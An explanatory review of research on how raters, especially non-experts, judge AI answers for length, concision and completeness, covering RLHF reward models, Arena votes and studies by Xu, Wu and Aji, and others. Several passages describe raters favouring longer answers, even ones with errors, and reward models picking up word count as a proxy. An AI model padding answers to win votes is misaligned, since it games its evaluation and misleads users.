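# Non-expert raters' preference for concise AI answers, and the trade-off between brevity and completeness

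## How AI answers are rated, and the difference between short, concise and complete

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. To compare models and train new ones, developers need to tell better answers from worse ones. Software can check the answer when a question has a checkable result, as in arithmetic or programming. Much of what people ask, such as for advice on a sore knee, has no such result and needs an answer of a paragraph or more. Researchers call this task long-form question answering. Two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common, so developers ask people to read the answers and judge them.

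Most raters, also called annotators, are not experts in what they rate. They are paid contractors or ordinary users who judge answers about medicine and law as well as recipes and holiday plans. Developers train models on these judgements, so if many raters prefer brief answers, or long ones, that preference can shape the answers everyone gets.

### How people rate an answer

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes a public website, now called Arena, that collects these comparisons. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking.

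Companies that collect comparisons for training often ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a five-step scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight steps, which rules out a tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a win for one answer before training. The training data therefore didn't record whether a rater preferred the winning answer slightly or strongly.

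Raters can instead give a single answer a numerical score. On the sample scale in Lambert's book, an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful gets a 5, and one that is partly correct but confusing or incomplete gets a 2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters for that paper scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, on matters such as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice. None covered whether the answer left out something the asker needed.

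To collect comparisons for training, Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt (the text a user types in). This saves time, because ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36.

Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. If both answers omit the same warning, the rater still picks one, and the data contain no sign of the omission.

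### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. A screening test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The test was not meant to select for expertise in any subject. Because the contractors had not written most of the prompts, they also had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these guesses could be wrong.

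Arena's voters, by contrast, ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, though people often ask because they do not know the answer. Arena describes them as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Some surely know their subject well, so "non-expert" describes them only loosely. Companies also collect judgements inside their own products, by showing a user two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

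Expert raters, who have training in the question's subject, are slower and harder to find. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, who reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At that pace, an expert completes perhaps twenty comparisons in a working day, but a training set needs tens of thousands.

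### From choices to trained behaviour

To turn votes into a leaderboard, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests that resembles the rating system for chess players. It assigns every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

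Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning the vote. A one-point lead on this scale gives A a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The ranking software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Developers enter unreleased models in Arena under code names, so the votes can influence which version they release.

A reward model applies the same formula to individual answers. It is a language model modified to read a question and an answer and output a single number. During training it scores the answer the rater chose and the one the rater rejected, and the formula converts the difference between their scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training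 adjusts the reward model over many thousands of pairs to reduce the total penalty.

Only the differences between scores matter here, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and adds that it is "not an absolute measurement device". The training data contain the two answers and the rater's verdict, but not the reasons for it. Any feature that tends to go with winning helps lower the penalty, and word count is an easy feature to pick up.

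In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also covers, skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both approaches train the chatbot on raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that in their work these were mostly the preferences of their own contractors and researchers.

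A large language model (LLM) can also rate answers in place of a person. An LLM judge receives a question, one or two answers and written instructions, and returns a score or a choice. A developer can state the judge's standard in a sentence, whereas a reward model has to learn its standard from thousands of human choices. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) instructed one LLM judge to score conciseness from 0 to 10 and another to pick the more concise of two answers. LLM judges cost little to run and developers now use them widely, but they have not replaced human raters. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

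### Short, concise and complete

Discussions of length tend to confuse shortness, concision and completeness. An answer is short if it has few words. It is concise if it contains what the asker needs and little else, so a concise answer to a hard question may fill a page. It is complete if it contains every point the asker needs. Padding is anything a writer could remove without losing information the asker needs.

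For the question "Is it safe to reheat cooked rice?", the Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker*, an advice page from the UK's food-safety regulator, gives four directly relevant points. The rice should be chilled quickly, ideally within an hour, and kept in the fridge for no more than a day. It should be steaming hot all the way through when reheated, and it should never be reheated more than once.

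A short answer, with 10 words and one of the four points:

> Yes, if it is steaming hot all the way through.

A concise answer, with 40 words and all four:

> Yes, if you chill it quickly, ideally within an hour, keep it in the fridge for no more than a day, and reheat it only once, until it is steaming hot all the way through.

A padded answer, with 120 words and the same four:

> That's a great question, and one that many people ask! The short answer is yes, you can reheat cooked rice, but there are a few important things to keep in mind. First of all, it is important to chill the rice quickly, and ideally you should do this within an hour. Once it is chilled, keep it in the fridge, and make sure it stays there for no more than a day. When the time comes to reheat it, heat it until it is steaming hot all the way through. Last but not least, remember never to reheat it more than once. If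 you follow these simple tips, you can enjoy your leftover rice with confidence. I hope this helps!

The short answer is true but incomplete, and following it could still make someone ill. Uncooked rice can carry spores of a bacterium, *Bacillus cereus*, that survive cooking. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Safe method* sheet for caterers, the bacteria multiply in rice left at room temperature and may produce toxins that reheating does not remove. A person who leaves a pan of rice out overnight and then heats it until it steams has fully followed the short answer but could still become ill.

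Cutting the padded answer down in stages shows where brevity begins to cost something.

| Version | Words | Needed points |
|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 120 | 4 |
| Concise answer | 40 | 4 |
| Concise answer without the warning against a second reheating | 33 | 3 |
| The same, also without the fridge limit | 21 | 2 |
| Short answer | 10 | 1 |

The answer can be shortened by 80 words without losing information. After that, each cut in the table removes something the asker needs. A terse writer could fit the four points into about twenty words instead of forty ("Yes, if chilled within an hour, refrigerated for at most a day…"), but the answer would be harder to read. There is still some minimum length, and an editor has to choose between brevity and completeness only near it.

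A test for wasted words is not enough to find that floor. The short answer and the concise answer each use ten words per needed point, so they are equally economical by that measure. Ghafari and colleagues describe conciseness in two ways, which give different results for the ten-word short answer. In their introduction, a concise answer is the shortest one that still covers the necessary content, which the short answer does not. Under their formal definition, an answer is concise if no word can be removed without harming its meaning and accuracy, and the short answer arguably qualifies.

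What an answer needs to include also depends on who is asking and where. The one-day limit is British advice, while *Treat your leftovers right*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, allows two days for leftovers with rice. Someone with takeaway rice also needs to know that the kitchen may already have reheated it once. A biology student would be most interested in the explanation about spores, which would be padding for a cook in a hurry. Ghafari and colleagues raise the same difficulty with regulatory disclosures in finance, which can look redundant to a reader but are still required.

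### The puzzle about length

Research on roughly the same kind of rater seems to point in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues compared the reasons experts and crowd workers give for their choices, and describe the crowd workers as preferring short, to-the-point answers even where these might be incomplete. Yet Lambert lists verbosity among the well-known biases of human preference data, and engineers put considerable effort into stopping models from gaining votes by writing more.

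Preferences for shorter answers are hard to interpret partly because "shorter" covers different comparisons. A rater who prefers the 40-word rice answer to the 120-word one has rejected padding, while one who prefers the 10-word answer to the 40-word one has given up three safety points, knowingly or not. A vote either way between the 10-word and 120-word answers is ambiguous, because the longer one has both more padding and more of what the asker needs.

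The studies also measure different things. Some collect stated reasons, meaning what raters say decided their choice. These can include considerations that can't be seen from a vote alone, but a rater could give "short and to the point" as the reason for choosing either the 40-word answer or the 10-word one, and a rater who has never heard of the fridge limit cannot name its absence as a reason.

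A controlled experiment deliberately changes the answer and keeps everything else the same. If raters score the padded rice answer above the concise one, the extra words must be the reason, because both answers contain the same facts. Removing the fridge limit instead tests whether raters notice missing information.

Rating records, such as the votes on Arena, show which answers large numbers of people choose on questions they care about. However, the answers being compared can differ in content as well as length. Longer answers may win because they look thorough or because they contain more of what the voter needed, and it is impossible to determine which from their win rate alone.

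Tests of understanding measure what readers learn from an answer rather than which answer they prefer. For example, a researcher gives each reader one of the rice answers, then asks what to do with a pan of rice that has been on the stove since last night. A reader may like the ten-word answer best and still get this question wrong.

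## The reasons experts and crowd workers give for their choices

The claim that non-expert raters favour concise answers, even incomplete ones, comes from the paper by Xu and colleagues. They asked experts to compare long answers and explain their choices, then read these explanations alongside ones that non-expert raters had written for an earlier OpenAI project.

### Fifty explanations from each group

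Xu and colleagues chose 13 experts from 35 candidates after a paid pilot. The experts covered biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. The questions, 20 per field, came from two Reddit forums where people ask for explanations and readers vote the replies up or down. For each question, an expert read two answers, picked the better one and wrote a paragraph defending the choice. Three experts judged every pair in biology and in history, two in physics and in economics, and one in each of the other fields, for a total of 260 judgements on 140 pairs.

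In 75 of the pairs, one answer was a popular Reddit reply and the other came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. People wrote both answers in the other 65 pairs. Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for a long answer with examples, but its answers averaged 93 words, compared with 108 for the human ones. Averaged across the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the Reddit reply 62% of the time.

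The non-expert explanations came from a different experiment. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Their contractors compared pairs of answers and could add a comment. Xu and colleagues randomly selected 50 explanations from each group, all comparing a human answer with a model's. They noted which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which of these had decided the choice.

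Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and crowd workers in 20 of theirs. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The two groups named ease of understanding equally often, and it decided more choices than any other quality. Xu and colleagues describe the crowd workers as "far more likely" than the experts to treat conciseness and specificity as decisive.

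Xu and colleagues report that the crowd workers liked answers that were short and to the point, but also preferred specific details to generalities, so they were not simply looking for the fewest words. An answer can easily do both if it gives the relevant facts and leaves out the rest. People tend to omit the preference for specific details when they repeat the finding.

Xu and colleagues suggest that crowd workers mention conciseness and specificity so often because these are easier for them to judge than accuracy or completeness. In one of their examples, a person asked why people go bald on top of the head but keep hair at the sides. GPT-3's answer cited the greater sensitivity of the follicles on top to a hormone, which it named, and the lower sun exposure at the sides. The Reddit reply offered only a theory about scalp tension. The expert chose GPT-3's answer because it covered two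 causes, but noted that both answers had missed genetics. A rater who knows nothing about baldness can tell which answer lists more causes, but not that both leave out a major one.

The expert's reasoning here is questionable. The expert attributed 95% of baldness to a hereditary condition, so the sun could cause few cases, yet counted the remark about the sun in GPT-3's favour. Experts can also reward an answer for the number of points it makes.

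### Concise answers and incomplete ones

Xu and colleagues wrote that the short answers crowd workers preferred might be incomplete, but they did not count how many were. A few of the comments they print show that the same praise can apply in different ways.

One WebGPT contractor compared two answers to a question about austerity and preferred the one that was "much more concise". The contractor also noted that it covered two possible meanings of the question, while the other answer was too detailed and argued needlessly. The preferred answer had less padding and was, if anything, more complete. Another contractor preferred the longer of two explanations of why the solar system is flat, describing it as useful and detailed and the shorter one as too brief to be understandable.

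An economics expert praised an answer about inflation as concise, factual and easy to understand, while acknowledging that there was more to inflation than it covered. The expert accepted this omission for the sake of a reader with no background in economics. A non-expert might also call the answer concise, but without knowing that anything was missing.

Completeness was the deciding reason in only 12 of the experts' 50 explanations. Experts also disagreed with each other about what mattered. In one physics pair, an expert rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves because the two kinds of wave move differently. Another expert chose that answer because the comparison made it easier to picture.

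### Whether the differences could be chance

With 50 explanations per group, a difference can easily arise from which ones happened to be in the sample. A standard test divides the difference between the two shares by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / 50)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups, and p is the share in the two combined. By convention, a difference counts as more than chance if z is above 1.96, which happens less than 5% of the time when the groups are really the same.

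Experts cite accuracy 72% of the time and crowd workers 40% (z = 3.2). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 800 samples. Experts cite completeness 24% of the time and crowd workers 12% (z = 1.6), a difference that chance alone would produce about once in eight samples. The evidence that experts cite completeness more often is therefore weak, although the difference is in the expected direction.

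By the same formula, if five of the 50 experts had named conciseness, at least 13 crowd workers would have to name it for the result to pass the threshold. If ten experts had named it, at least 19 crowd workers would have to.

These calculations treat each explanation as if a different person wrote it, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Only 13 experts wrote the expert explanations. On the WebGPT project, five contractors supplied about half of the data. If they wrote a similar share of the comments, one contractor who strongly disliked wordy answers could have added several mentions of conciseness.

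Whoever reads the explanations also has to decide what counts as a mention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made similar judgments in *Diverging Preferences* when they classified why raters disagree. Three of them labelled the same examples separately, and their agreement was 0.58 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but another team would probably get somewhat different counts from the 100 explanations that Xu and colleagues read.

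### Different tasks for the two groups

The experts also wrote far more, averaging 174 words per explanation, compared with 46 for the crowd workers' optional WebGPT comments. This gave the experts more chances to mention each quality. Per thousand words, the crowd workers mentioned accuracy about twice as often as the experts did. That comparison overcorrects for length, because people usually give their main reason first and then elaborate, but it shows that the experts mentioned accuracy more often partly because they wrote more. The result for conciseness is more robust to the difference in length, because crowd workers cited it more often even though they wrote about a quarter as much.

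Xu and colleagues had also told the experts what to write about. The form asked them to compare the two answers, where relevant, on false assumptions, coverage of everything in the question, grammar, ease of following, irrelevant information and factual errors. Coverage and factual errors correspond to completeness and accuracy. Conciseness was not on the list, though irrelevant information is close to it.

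For each answer, the WebGPT contractors instead rated how trustworthy its references were, then marked every claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. They then compared the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and finally on overall usefulness. Most of these steps were optional 90% of the time, but the overall rating was always required, and Nakano and colleagues used only that rating for training.

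For the overall rating, Nakano and colleagues gave the contractors a rough order of priorities:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it has additional helpful information, even if this doesn't answer the question directly
4. how coherent it is, and whether its citations have errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains

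This list has no rule about length. It ranks helpful extras above the absence of irrelevant material, which should, if anything, favour longer answers. But every added sentence could include an unsupported claim, the most serious fault on the list, and gives the contractor another claim to mark. A contractor who followed the procedure closely might therefore come to prefer short answers even without a taste for brevity. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour, though, so the contractors gained nothing by favouring answers that were quicker to check.

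The instructions also affected what accuracy meant. Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, not to research whether it was true. In one comment that Xu and colleagues classed under accuracy, a crowd worker objected that an answer about chemical bonds included a claim that was not in its sources. An expert's equivalent complaint would be that the claim was wrong.

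"Crowd worker" describes these raters only loosely. Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, whom they describe as highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree. The contractors worked from a video and a detailed instruction document, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They were non-experts only in that they may not have studied the subject of the question. People who do small online tasks for a few cents each might give quite different reasons for their choices.

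Perhaps the most important difference is in the answers each group judged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions differed, but so did the kinds of answers being compared. The experts compared a Reddit reply with an answer from a model that had no web access, and neither had to cite sources. One or both might well contain errors or leave much of the question unanswered. In the WebGPT pairs that Xu and colleagues sampled, a person and a model had each searched the web and written an answer with references, in a similar style. When both answers are well supported and address the question, a rater has to choose on some other basis, and wordiness is an obvious one. Experts might also have mentioned conciseness more often if they had judged the WebGPT pairs.

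### Whether the raters chose shorter answers

Xu and colleagues also tested automatic methods for predicting which answer people would prefer, including a crude baseline that always picks the longer answer. The baseline's accuracy therefore shows how often raters chose the longer answer.

They used the choices of the experts and the WebGPT contractors, as well as ratings from a 2021 study of long-form question answering by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, who also employed non-experts. The margins in the table are 95% ranges, calculated as if every pair were independent.

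| Raters | Answers in each pair | Pairs | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Human and GPT-3, or both human | 129 | 68% (±8) |
| WebGPT contractors | Human and model | 637 | 52% (±4) |
| WebGPT contractors | Both by models | 1,923 | 57% (±2) |
| Krishna and colleagues' raters | Human and model | 419 | 61% (±5) |
| Krishna and colleagues' raters | Both by models | 370 | 48% (±5) |

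None of the non-expert groups reliably chose the shorter answer. In two of the four comparisons they leaned towards the longer one, and in the other two the result was too close to 50% to show a preference. The experts, whose stated reasons emphasise accuracy and completeness, chose the longer answer more often than any non-expert group. Length alone predicted the experts' choices almost as well as a version of GPT-3 that Xu and colleagues had trained to predict them, which was right 69% of the time. Two experts judging the same pair agreed about 80% of the time.

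The crowd workers mentioned conciseness more than the experts did, but they did not choose short answers more often than long ones. The table supports only the weaker claim that they favored longer answers less than the experts did, and this is clear only for the WebGPT contractors. The seven-point gap between the experts and Krishna and colleagues' raters on human and model pairs is within the margin of error.

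Experts chose the longer answer 68% of the time, but this may not reflect a preference for length, because the longer answer in their pairs was often better for other reasons. The clearest example is history. In history pairs that included a GPT-3 answer, the human answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's were far shorter, and experts preferred the human answer 76% of the time. Someone judging only on depth and accuracy would have chosen the longer answer in most of these pairs.

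The 61% figure for length among Krishna and colleagues' raters has a similar explanation. Human answers in that study averaged 300 words and model answers 182, and the raters preferred the human answer 81% of the time. The models were much weaker than today's, so the longer answer was usually also the more competent one. In the WebGPT data, human answers were shorter, averaging 112 words to the model's 137, and the contractors preferred the human answer 61% of the time. A preference for the better writer therefore raised the figure for length in Krishna and colleagues' study and lowered it in the WebGPT data.

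Pairs of model answers avoid this problem. The figures for these pairs are 57% among the WebGPT contractors, suggesting a slight preference for longer answers, and 48% among Krishna and colleagues' raters, suggesting none. Even in these pairs, the longer answer may have contained more of what the asker needed. There are no expert judgements of such pairs for comparison.

The WebGPT contractors also rated coherence, meaning whether an answer makes sense and is easy to follow. When they compared a human answer with a model answer, the shorter one won on coherence 62% of the time but won overall only 48% of the time. The contractors seem to have found the shorter answers easier to read but not more useful. Part of the shorter answers' advantage on coherence probably comes from who wrote them, because the human answers were shorter on average and won on coherence in 70% of pairs.

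The 50 crowd explanations came from the same kind of pair, a human answer against a model's. Conciseness was therefore a frequent reason even though raters in this setting chose the longer answer about half the time. This is possible because raters can credit a shorter answer with being concise or a longer one with being specific. Crowd workers gave both reasons more often than experts did, as one would expect if they found the two answers about equally trustworthy and described whatever stood out about the one they liked.

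### Reasons in other studies

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) mainly compares how well models write with how well they understand. In one part of the study, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared answers by GPT-4 with answers by people, and the reasons they gave varied with the answer they chose. When they preferred GPT-4's answer, as they often did, they tended to cite its length, style and informativeness. When they preferred the human answer, they tended to cite its brevity and conciseness.

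The workers gave these reasons by ticking boxes. In the paper's example, the boxes include "The response is shorter and so more to the point" and a matching one for a response that is longer and so more descriptive, so workers could cite length in favour of either answer. Other boxes covered grammar, style and concise answers without irrelevant information, but none covered completeness or accuracy, even though workers were told to choose the more correct answer. The example question was why a man named Austin went for a drink after a rough day at work. The human answer was "Settle down", and the other was nearly 70 words about stress, relief and solace. With pairs like this, length was almost bound to come up as a reason.

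In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 102 raters, most of them British, read first-person accounts of personal dilemmas, such as one from a doctoral student whose mother complains of neglect. For each dilemma, they chose between two pieces of advice written by language models and ticked their reasons. They described the advice they preferred as emotionally intelligent 61% of the time, actionable 55%, clear 53% and concise only 16%.

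If non-experts generally fixated on conciseness, it should have scored higher here, especially since Zhao and colleagues told the raters to consider whether each response was too long or verbose. But they also asked the models for at most 250 words and cut off anything beyond that, so no response was very long and brevity had little chance to matter. Raters could hardly tick the box saying that the best response was "less verbose" when the longer response had won. If the shorter response won half the time, raters ticked the box for about a third of the responses it could have described. The study also had no experts to compare the raters with, because judging advice about a family quarrel takes no special training.

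Zhao and colleagues also had 20 language models judge the same kind of advice, and sorted 1,000 of the models' explanations into 38 reasons. "More actionable" was the most common reason, "more comprehensive" was second, and "less verbose" was ninth. The models tended not to cite comprehensiveness and brevity together, which suggests that they usually preferred an answer for one or the other.

How often conciseness comes up as a reason depends on how much the answers differ in length, how good they are otherwise, and which reasons the researchers offer as options. The three sets of reasons therefore do not point to a fixed weight that non-experts give to conciseness.

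Preferences about length also depend on the individual rater. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two large collections of ratings where several people had judged the same pair of answers. Verbosity was the most common source of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the disputed pairs they classified from one collection and 44% from the other. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. These are the researchers' interpretations, not the raters' own explanations, but they suggest that the figures near 50% in the table above may reflect strong, opposing preferences about length rather than indifference to it.

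In MultiPref, one of the two collections, experts and crowd workers judged the same answers, which they did not do in Xu and colleagues' comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two ordinary crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. A researcher could therefore count how often each group prefers the longer answer without worrying that the questions or the quality of the answers differed. *ResponseRank* instead used the ratings to train a reward model. Its experiments drew one of the four ratings for each pair at random, to imitate the way developers usually collect training data, so the model learned from experts and crowd workers without distinguishing between them.

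## Experiments that change the length of an answer on purpose

Answers by different writers differ in more than length, so some researchers isolate its effect by preparing a longer and a shorter version of the same answer and seeing which one raters choose. They can cut information from an answer or add padding, and raters seem to respond to these two changes in opposite ways.

### An exact answer or a whole paragraph

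Computer scientists were asking how much text people want in an answer long before chatbots existed. By 2003, question-answering programs could find simple facts in a collection of documents, and the field's main competition had just begun to accept only the exact answer, such as a name or a date. In *What Makes a Good Answer?*, Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003) tested whether readers wanted only that. They showed 32 students, all with a strong background in computer science, answers from an encyclopaedia in four formats: the exact answer alone, or the answer with the sentence, the paragraph or the entire article it came from.

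The students liked the paragraph best and the exact answer least. Many found the whole article too long and said that a single sentence added little to the exact answer. For example, "he was born on March 14, 1879" gives no more information than the date alone.

Students used the extra text partly to check the answer. In one part of the experiment, they started with the exact answer and could ask for more text before accepting or rejecting it. On average, they asked for at least a paragraph when the source was labeled biased or unknown, and somewhat less when it was labeled trusted. The program never gave a wrong answer, but some students said they did not trust the computer.

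When students had to find several related facts, such as Marilyn Monroe's real name and birthplace, they typed fewer than half as many queries with whole articles as with exact answers, because the extra text also contained the next fact they needed. They did not finish significantly faster.

The exact answer was complete in the strict sense that it fully answered the question, but the students wanted more because they needed information beyond what they had asked for. Every added sentence came from an encyclopaedia and was informative, so the experiment provides little evidence about padding.

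### Answers of 50 and 100 words

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a much larger experiment, formally published in 2025, with two groups of human raters. They chose 40 general questions that most people could answer, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, programming and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question: one correct, three with factual errors of increasing seriousness, and two that were factually correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. It wrote each kind in about 100 words and in about 50, making 12 types of answer. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit.

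The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing every type of answer with every other, in both orders and for all 40 questions, gives 5,280 comparisons. 377 Mechanical Turk workers judged them, about 14 each. They could declare a tie, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each verdict.

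The second group was 20 "experts", who judged only 200 of the comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. They were well-educated readers rather than subject experts. All had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but it could be in any subject, and Wu and Aji had deliberately chosen questions that needed no specialist knowledge.

Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If answer types A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

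E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with 174 Elo points equal to one point on the earlier scale. Each type starts at about 1,000, and after every comparison its rating changes to

R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two types have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The result depends on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the order shuffled.

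| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

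Both groups rated the longer version higher in every row. Its average lead was about 93 points among crowd workers (an expected score of 63% under the formula) and about 154 among experts (71%). The expected score counts a tie as half a win. The lead was much larger with GPT-4 as the judge, averaging 316 points, or an expected score of 86%.

The crowd workers also rated the long answers with major errors (1025) above the short correct ones (970). These ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one. Experts preferred the short correct answers, rating them 1029 and the long ones with major errors 892, which implies a score of 69% for the short correct answer.

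### Whether crowd workers cared less about length

Crowd workers appear to prefer longer answers, but less strongly than better-educated readers do. That would fit the comparisons by Xu and colleagues, in which experts chose the longer answer more often than any crowd group did. But there are several reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

Careless votes shrink Elo gaps. Someone who clicks at random favours neither answer, so random votes pull all the ratings together. The crowd workers were probably careless fairly often, since their verdicts matched the experts' barely more often than chance would (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). Suppose that three-eighths of the crowd's votes were random and the rest followed the experts' preferences. The crowd's score for the longer version would then be

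0.625 × 71% + 0.375 × 50% ≈ 63%,

which is the figure that the crowd's ratings imply. Carelessness alone could therefore explain why the crowd seemed to care less about length.

Random votes cannot explain how the crowd treated errors. Experts' ratings imply that a long correct answer would score 83% against a long one with major errors. Mixing in the same proportion of random votes would reduce this to about 70%, but the crowd's ratings imply only 59%. Relative to length, factual errors mattered much less to the crowd workers than to experts. Halving the length of the correct 100-word answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with experts, while major errors lowered it by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with experts.

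This comparison within each group is more reliable than comparing 93 with 154, because noise shrinks both penalties. It suggests that the crowd workers stood out more for their tolerance of errors than for any particular preference about length.

The expert sample is also small. About 109 of the 200 comparisons would have been between a long answer and a short one, so the experts' average gap has a margin of error of roughly 65 points. The 61-point difference between the two groups could therefore be due to chance.

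Wu and Aji themselves report that experts showed the least bias towards length of any judges they tested, based on how often each kind of judge picked the longer answer. This seems to contradict the ratings, but the experts declared more ties, and the way ties are counted could explain the difference. For example, if experts picked the longer answer 50% of the time, the shorter 20%, and tied on 30%, while the crowd picked the longer answer 55% of the time, the shorter 35%, and tied on 10%, the crowd would have chosen the longer answer more often. Yet with each tie counted as half a win, the longer answer would score 65% among experts and 60% among the crowd.

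The instructions may also have encouraged a preference for longer answers. Wu and Aji say they expected this preference because their criteria for the judges included level of detail. A 100-word answer about stress has room for more suggestions than a 50-word one, so a rater who chose it for its detail was following the instructions. The experiment did not measure whether the additional suggestions were useful.

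In a further test, Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. They defined helpfulness partly by the depth of the response, and experts rated the long correct answer 229 points above the short one for helpfulness, compared with 62 points for the crowd. Both groups also rated the long version as more accurate, by 140 points among experts and 93 among the crowd, although neither version contained any errors. GPT-4's gap on accuracy was only 42 points. Length therefore influenced people even when they were asked to judge accuracy on its own.

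### Making an answer longer without adding to it

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change the wording of an answer while keeping its content fixed. They took 100 single-sentence questions that people had typed into Arena and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one. They then told the model to make its answer longer but "change *nothing* else", and to shorten that longer version with the same restriction. Raters compared the two rewrites without seeing the original answer.

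Comparing two rewrites may seem roundabout, but it solves a real problem. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed the method to find out which features of an answer affect a reward model's score. A language model that is asked to change one feature tends to change others too. For example, it will usually fix typos along the way. If the original answer has typos and the longer version does not, the longer version may score higher because of its spelling. Rewriting the longer version again produces a short answer without typos, so the comparison is fair in that respect. If R is the reward model's score, the estimated effect of length is the average of

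R(longer rewrite) − R(shorter rewrite of the longer rewrite).

Reber and colleagues proved that this kind of estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must be the same on average whether the model is adding or removing the feature being tested, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has that feature.

The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model is likely to add facts when it has to lengthen an answer and to drop some when it has to shorten one. Rewriting twice cannot cancel these changes, because they go in opposite directions.

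In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the two answers differ in content and style as well as length. The 10-word answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word answer adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and that resistance training is what builds muscle. Someone planning to take up exercise could well need both details. The longer answer also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so a rater could reject it for its style as easily as for its length.

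Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited raters from the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The raters had passed the site's test for AI-related tasks, but the study did not require subject knowledge. Three people judged each pair and wrote a short justification, and the majority decided the result. The researchers removed pairs with no clear winner, which left 89. The majority preferred the longer version in 30 of them (33.7%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points).

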